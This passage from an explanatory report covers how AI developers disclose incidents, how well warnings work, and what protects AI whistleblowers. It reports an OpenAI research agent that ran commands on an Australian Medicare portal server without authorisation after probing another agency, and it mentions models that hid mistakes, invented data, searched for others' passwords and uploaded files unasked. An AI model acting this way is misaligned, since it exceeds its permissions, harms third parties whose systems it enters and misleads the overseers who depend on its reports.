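| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
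| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about the breach. |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details. |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach. |
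| 28 September | OpenAI apologises. |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from Australian lawmakers. |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

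Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and he objected to its use of a public mailbox. He had no evidence that the breach affected any individual. He announced a taskforce to review the incident and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, but considered the delay utterly unacceptable.

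OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August and wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the government a full account. It now accepts that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner", as quoted by Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the response. The company says it has blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have detected the agent and alerted staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded to lawmakers that it had botched its handling of the breach.

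For nearly eight of the roughly 12 weeks between the breach and the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It then investigated for another 29 days. During that time it knew that a government server would carry out a stranger's instructions, while the agency that could have fixed the server did not know. The agent had done little damage, but somebody else could have used the same flaw to do more. A short message on 12 August would have been enough for the agency to start work, and OpenAI could have sent the full account later.

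The email's content was better than its timing. OpenAI described what the model had done, named an affected web page, said it had no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and wrote of a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", as a researcher would when reporting a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI was also responsible for the AI agent that had already used the flaw to enter the agency's server. Coordinated disclosure is designed for reporting flaws. Because there had also been an intrusion, OpenAI should have phoned the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs a 24-hour hotline, and then confirmed that someone had understood the message.

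The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia waited 12 days to contact OpenAI about the briefing it had offered, according to a Guardian timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The public heard about the breach two weeks after the email. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready to. Albanese said the government had needed the time to establish the facts, which is close to the excuse OpenAI gave. It was a better excuse for delaying the public announcement than for delaying a message to the people who could fix the vulnerability, since ordinary Australians didn't need to do anything.

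In both cases the developer was right to tell a government before telling the public. The cryptography companies had a reason to delay telling the public, because publishing their methods would have helped attackers. OpenAI had no comparable reason to delay telling Services Australia, which was the victim and the only organisation that could repair its own website.

### OpenAI's published incidents

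On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, invented data, searched public code for other people's passwords to online services, and uploaded files to the public internet without asking. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach. Services Australia had only just confirmed the flaw, so OpenAI had a decent security reason to leave it out that week.

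Under the new system, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. OpenAI may still publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

These deadlines are shortest in the cases where speed matters least to outsiders. A model that hides mistakes inside OpenAI's training system qualifies for the fast track, while a model that breaks into someone else's computer would probably go on the slow one. OpenAI took about 20 business days to report the Medicare breach after its staff had documented it, and a similar breach could take just as long under the new system. A separate deadline for telling the victim, perhaps 24 hours after OpenAI has good reason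 to suspect a break-in, would fix this without forcing OpenAI to publish anything early.

The threshold for disclosure is another weak point. OpenAI decided that its agent's contact with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not need to be disclosed because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the documents released to parliament describe a failed attempt to get non-public data there. If that description is right, the contact was a near miss, and the institute had good reason to want to know about it.

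By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of the latest as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. This record is embarrassing, but OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, since other developers may have had similar incidents and disclosed fewer of them. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them (Smalley and Greig). Leaving out the names may protect the victims, but it means a victim's customers can't find out whether their data was at risk unless the victim tells them.

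### Whether warnings work

A warning can reach the right people on time and still change nothing. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent people simulated scam emails and observed how they responded to browser warnings about the links. Of those who saw a warning that blocked the page and made them choose how to proceed, 79% heeded it, but only one participant heeded a warning that did not interrupt them.

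*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded in practice to more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and scam warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, so most of these warnings worked. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Those warnings often appear on harmless sites, which teaches people to dismiss them.

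Repetition also makes warnings less effective. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing, but dropped less if the warning's appearance kept changing. A warning at the bottom of every chatbot reply never interrupts, never changes, and appears mostly under answers that are fine, all features that these studies found to weaken warnings.

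Developers seem to be dropping disclaimers, at least for medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in just under 1% in 2025. A user who gets a wrong dose will therefore usually see nothing in the answer to make them doubt it. Users may have ignored the old disclaimers, though, so the decline does not show that they are worse off.

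The wording of a caveat can affect how people use an AI's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool wrote "I'm not sure, but" before an answer, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The effect of impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" was weaker and could have been due to chance.

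A vaguer warning may only make people distrust everything a system tells them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people worked on logic problems or numerical estimates with advice from a language model. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. Some reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not help people judge better when to rely on the model.

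These experiments measured clicks and answers, not injuries. The evidence on injuries comes mostly from medicine, and some of it is worrying. In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and the warnings got heavy newspaper coverage. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend. The study used overdoses of psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and these rose by 22%. Critics dispute whether such overdoses are a good measure of suicide attempts, and the study found no change in completed suicides. But the fall in treatment shows how easily people can take "watch for this side effect" to mean "stop taking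 this". A developer that warns about a chatbot should therefore tell people which uses are still safe.

### What a usable warning contains

A warning should state what the danger is, who is exposed, how sure the developer is, what readers should do now, and when to expect the next update. AECL's letter about the Therac-25 covered only what to do. The cryptography statement covers the danger and the response reasonably well, but leaves out which systems are exposed and when the next update will come.

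Developers often don't say how sure they are, perhaps because it feels like admitting weakness. Knowing this helps readers, who can take an easy precaution on weak evidence but may want stronger evidence before giving up a tool they rely on. The date of the next update is also useful, because without it readers can't tell whether silence means that the danger has passed or that the developer has stopped looking. Setting a date also makes it easier to publish early, since later findings can go in the update.

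Here is a warning about an invented fault in an invented chatbot called Fennel:

> **Fennel gave some parents the wrong dose of children's paracetamol (acetaminophen).** *Tuesday 16 March, 2 p.m.* **If you gave a child a dose that Fennel worked out between 2 and 16 March, call Poison Help now on 1-800-222-1222, even if the child seems well.** If the child is hard to wake or has trouble breathing, call 911. When people gave a child's weight in pounds, Fennel sometimes treated it as kilograms and suggested about twice the right dose. If you have not used Fennel to work out a child's dose since 2 March, this does not affect you. We have confirmed 14 wrong answers and expect to find more. We do not yet know whether any child has been harmed. We have switched off all of Fennel's answers about medicine doses. Follow the label or ask a pharmacist instead. Ask the doctor before you stop giving a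 prescribed medicine. We will post an update here by 5 p.m. on Friday 19 March, even if we have nothing new.

The instruction comes first because some parents will read no further. The dates let most users see quickly that they aren't affected, which limits needless alarm. The developer does not explain why the software confused the units, because it may not know yet and parents don't need to.

Before publishing the warning, the developer should test the draft on people who have never seen it. European drug regulators recommend a similar test for the leaflets in medicine packets, in which at least 90% of readers should be able to find a given piece of information and 90% of those should understand it. For a fault this urgent, the developer could ask ten people outside the team to read the warning and explain what they would do, which takes less than an hour.

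The developer should first switch off the dose answers. It should then call the poison centres, so that their staff know what to ask when parents ring, and publish the warning as soon as the centres are ready. It should send the warning to everyone who has asked Fennel about a child's medicine since 2 March, both by email and as a full-screen notice that they have to close. It should also post the warning publicly, because the person who asked may have been a babysitter who has since deleted the app.

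## What employees can do when their company stays silent

If a company finds a danger and tells no one, its employees may be the only people who know about it. They can press the company to act from within, report the danger to an authority or make it public. Each step brings in more people who could act, but also exposes more confidential information and puts the employee's job at greater risk.

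*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technologist who took several of these steps. He joined the US Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department's AI tool was supposed to save three to five days per decision. His first data suggested that it didn't, and he told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the department's approval.

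The department brought the tool back in a new version that relied on the same classifier, so in May the technologist went to the chief technology officer. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the technologist's contract. The department removed him on July 7, although it had rated his performance "Fully Successful". The board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed his case. In September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, a federal appeals court revived the case. The court found his allegations serious enough to be heard but has not decided whether the department punished him for speaking up.

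### The order of escalation

Different laws apply to private companies, but their staff face the same choices. Suppose an analyst at a chatbot company has data suggesting that a new, more affectionate voice causes 200 mental health crises a month among a million users, on top of the usual 1,000. The company has neither changed the voice nor warned anyone.

She should start by recording what she measured, when, whom she told and how they replied. The technologist's disclosures survived on appeal partly because they were detailed. But if she copies users' conversations to her own laptop, she invades their privacy and gives the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her. She is safer leaving the data where it is, noting dates and document titles, and asking a lawyer before copying anything.

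Then she needs someone else to check the result, because alarming findings are often wrong. Suppose a company's analysts test for 100 possible harms, of which five are real. If their tests catch 80% of the real ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will raise four true alarms and about five false ones. Colleagues who repeat the flagged tests on fresh data will confirm about three true alarms and hardly any false ones, so a confirmed alarm is about 93% likely to be real. Repeating a test does not correct a mistake that both tests share, such as overlooking that people in distress may prefer the affectionate voice. The best colleague to ask is therefore one who will look for other explanations. But checking takes time and may expose the colleague to retaliation too.

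Her manager can probably fix the problem faster than any outsider, and may know that a fix is already under way. The Council of the EU (2019) encouraged people to report internally first for similar reasons, saying that this helps to resolve risks early and prevents unjustified damage to reputations. But the manager may have approved the voice. The analyst should put her concern in writing and ask for something specific, such as a pause in the rollout. She should also set a deadline for an answer, because without one the manager can let the matter drop without refusing.

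A safety officer or the board can overrule the manager. In California, the largest developers must give some of their staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the state's AI law, SB 53. The text of the law on FindLaw requires the company to send the person who made the report monthly updates, and to share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Anonymity may not last, though. If only four people have seen a dataset, the company can easily guess which of them reported it, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not explicitly stop it from trying to find out. Going above the manager also brings the employee to the attention of people with more power over their job, as the technologist discovered.

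An authority can demand the logs that the analyst must not take with her, check whether other companies have the same problem, and keep her name out of the news. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The main weakness is that an authority may lack the expertise to understand the report or the power to act on it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law.

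Going public is the only step that reaches users directly, so it may be the only one that lets them protect themselves. But it should normally come last, because it has the least legal protection and the employee can't take it back. A newspaper may also exaggerate the finding, for example by turning "20% more crises, cause uncertain" into "chatbot drives users mad".

If the analyst follows this order and gives her managers two weeks, the board a month and an authority three months, she will have waited four and a half months, during which the voice may have caused 900 crises. She can shorten the wait by telling the authority while the board is still deliberating. If the danger is immediate, as with a chatbot that is giving parents the wrong doses, she should call the authority the same day she tells her manager.

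### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George wrote the best-known rules for when an employee may or must go public. He set them out in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, engineers may blow the whistle if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. they have told their superiors about it;
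3. their superiors did nothing effective, and they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

They must blow the whistle only if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George did not think that employees have to be heroes, and he concluded that Ford's engineers had not been obliged to go public.

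The analyst could satisfy the first three conditions. Two hundred crises a month is serious harm, even though the added risk to each user is only one in 5,000 a month. She would fail the fourth because her evidence is a statistical comparison based on private conversations, which an impartial observer could not check, and the company could reply that unhappy people choose the affectionate voice. She would probably fail the fifth too, since a company that disputes the finding may leave the voice as it is. By De George's rules, she may speak but doesn't have to. The rules therefore require least of employees when the public most depends on them, as in this case, where the harm is visible only in the company's logs and nobody else is likely to discover it.

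Critics such as the philosopher Gene James consider the rules too demanding. An employee often can't tell whether going public will work until they try it. Internal channels can also be hopeless or dangerous, and using all of them gives the company time to delete records.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in 1996 that the rules treat whistleblowers as passers-by who happen to be able to prevent an injury, when most are people whose own work is part of the problem. He added that whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking out and seldom prevent the harm. He proposed that employees must speak if they justifiably believe that their work contributes to serious wrongdoing by their organisation, including wrongs that injure nobody, such as deceiving the public. Under this rule, the analyst would have a much stronger duty if she had helped to design the voice and the company was advertising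 it as good for lonely people. But a billing employee who came across the same study might have no duty, even if they were the only person willing to report it.

The rules can also look too weak, because the conditions for permission do not mention evidence. An employee with a sincere but mistaken fear could raise it with every manager, have each one correctly explain the mistake, and still feel entitled to call a journalist.

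Both problems shrink if the standard of evidence depends on who receives the report. An authority can investigate in private, so an employee with good but inconclusive evidence of serious harm should report it to one, whether or not they expect to succeed. Going public should require evidence closer to the standard in De George's fourth condition, unless the danger is so urgent that there is no time to investigate.

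### Confidentiality and mistaken reports

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Users expect their conversations to stay private, and publishing a security flaw can help attackers. Staff also need to discuss unfinished research freely. If every worrying draft were leaked to the press, executives would have another reason not to commission studies of harm.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the danger itself. The analyst can usually report the finding without the data. Reporting that "crises are 20% more common among users of the new voice" reveals no one's messages and no code, and an authority that wants to check the claim can ask the company for the data. The ACM's code of ethics supports this approach, since it lets members disclose confidential evidence of wrongdoing only to appropriate authorities. The code is less clear about alarming findings that are not evidence of a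 violation. It accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act on a risk, but its confidentiality clause has no explicit exception for such findings.

A mistaken report can do harm. Some users would give up a chatbot that was helping them, much as many young people stopped taking antidepressants after official warnings about side effects. Colleagues could be wrongly suspected. The next employee with a valid concern would also find it harder to be heard. These harms are much smaller if the report goes only to a regulator, who can close the case.

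### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks but have only weak duties to share that knowledge with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

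The letter began with a dispute over exit agreements. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, his public account brought the group together.

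The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other benefits that staff have already earned;
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

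The last demand is the most radical, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go straight to the public. This limit is difficult to apply because a company and a frustrated employee will often disagree about whether a process is adequate.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate is crucial", while Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks*. OpenAI had by then backed down over the shares after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders,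 one of the signatories, objected that the company had not said whether it might still bar its critics from selling their shares, which would leave them holding private stock worth little to them.

Whistleblowers also complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports that in August 2024 two members of Congress asked about the company's whistleblower protections and whether the government needed to step in.

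California has since turned part of the second demand into law, and the EU protects some people who go public, but employees still fear retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and other employees may hesitate to speak up either way.

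### What the law protects

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | Does it protect going to the public or press? | Are harms short of catastrophe covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Breaches of the law | No | Only if they involve a breach |
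| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | Yes, under conditions | Only if they involve a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US, proposed | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, AI security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security | No | Yes, if they endanger health or safety |

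SB 53 would be of little use to the analyst. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, applies to a single incident, so her 200 separate crises a month would not count. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This definition excludes emotional dependence, discrimination and job losses. Any employee could report the company's false public statements about its catastrophic risks as a breach of SB 53, but not a false claim about loneliness.

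It is also unclear whom the law covers. LawAI thinks the phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" these risks could include most staff whose work relates to safety, or only a small team. The law does not cover contractors, although companies often use them to test models. Early drafts were broader, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two developers to which the law applied, OpenAI and xAI.

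For the employees it covers, SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

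The EU gives more people a right to speak, but mainly about breaches of the law. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the whistleblower directive covers reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not delay the provision that links the two laws. The AI Office has an online tool for such reports and aims to tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. The office can also act on the reports. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, inspect the models and impose fines.

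An employee who knows that a hiring tool is biased usually cannot use the AI Act to report it until December 2027, when most of the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to hiring. The analyst may be able to use the Act sooner. If her company's model is one of the most capable and the company hid a serious incident from the AI Office, she could report that as a breach. She could not use the Act to report that a lawful product makes people lonelier.

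Unlike the American laws, the directive protects some people who go to the press. They qualify under the article reproduced in *Public disclosures* if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation. The directive also shields them from liability for revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. These protections are close to the fourth demand in the "Right to Warn" letter, but they do not cover dangers that are legal.

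The US has no general federal law that protects private-sector employees who warn about dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body of the risk before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception, and LawAI notes that its law covers reports of significant harm to even a single person.

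The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. The analyst could argue that her finding was a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and take it to Congress, a regulator or her own managers. If the company punished her, she could get her job back with double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* but want several changes. As drafted, it protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could use any token response as a defence. The bill does not mention shares, which are often worth more to AI staff than their salaries. It also leaves out people at independent organisations that test models. Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public if other reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger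 is serious and imminent.

A discriminatory system could qualify under the bill if it broke federal law. A forecast of mass unemployment probably would not, because losing a job is not in itself a danger to health or safety, and a forecast is hard to call "specific".

Senators introduced the bill in May 2025 and sent it to a committee, which had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This gave the protections a better chance of a vote, but the amendment was still only a proposal in August. If the current Congress does not pass the original bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
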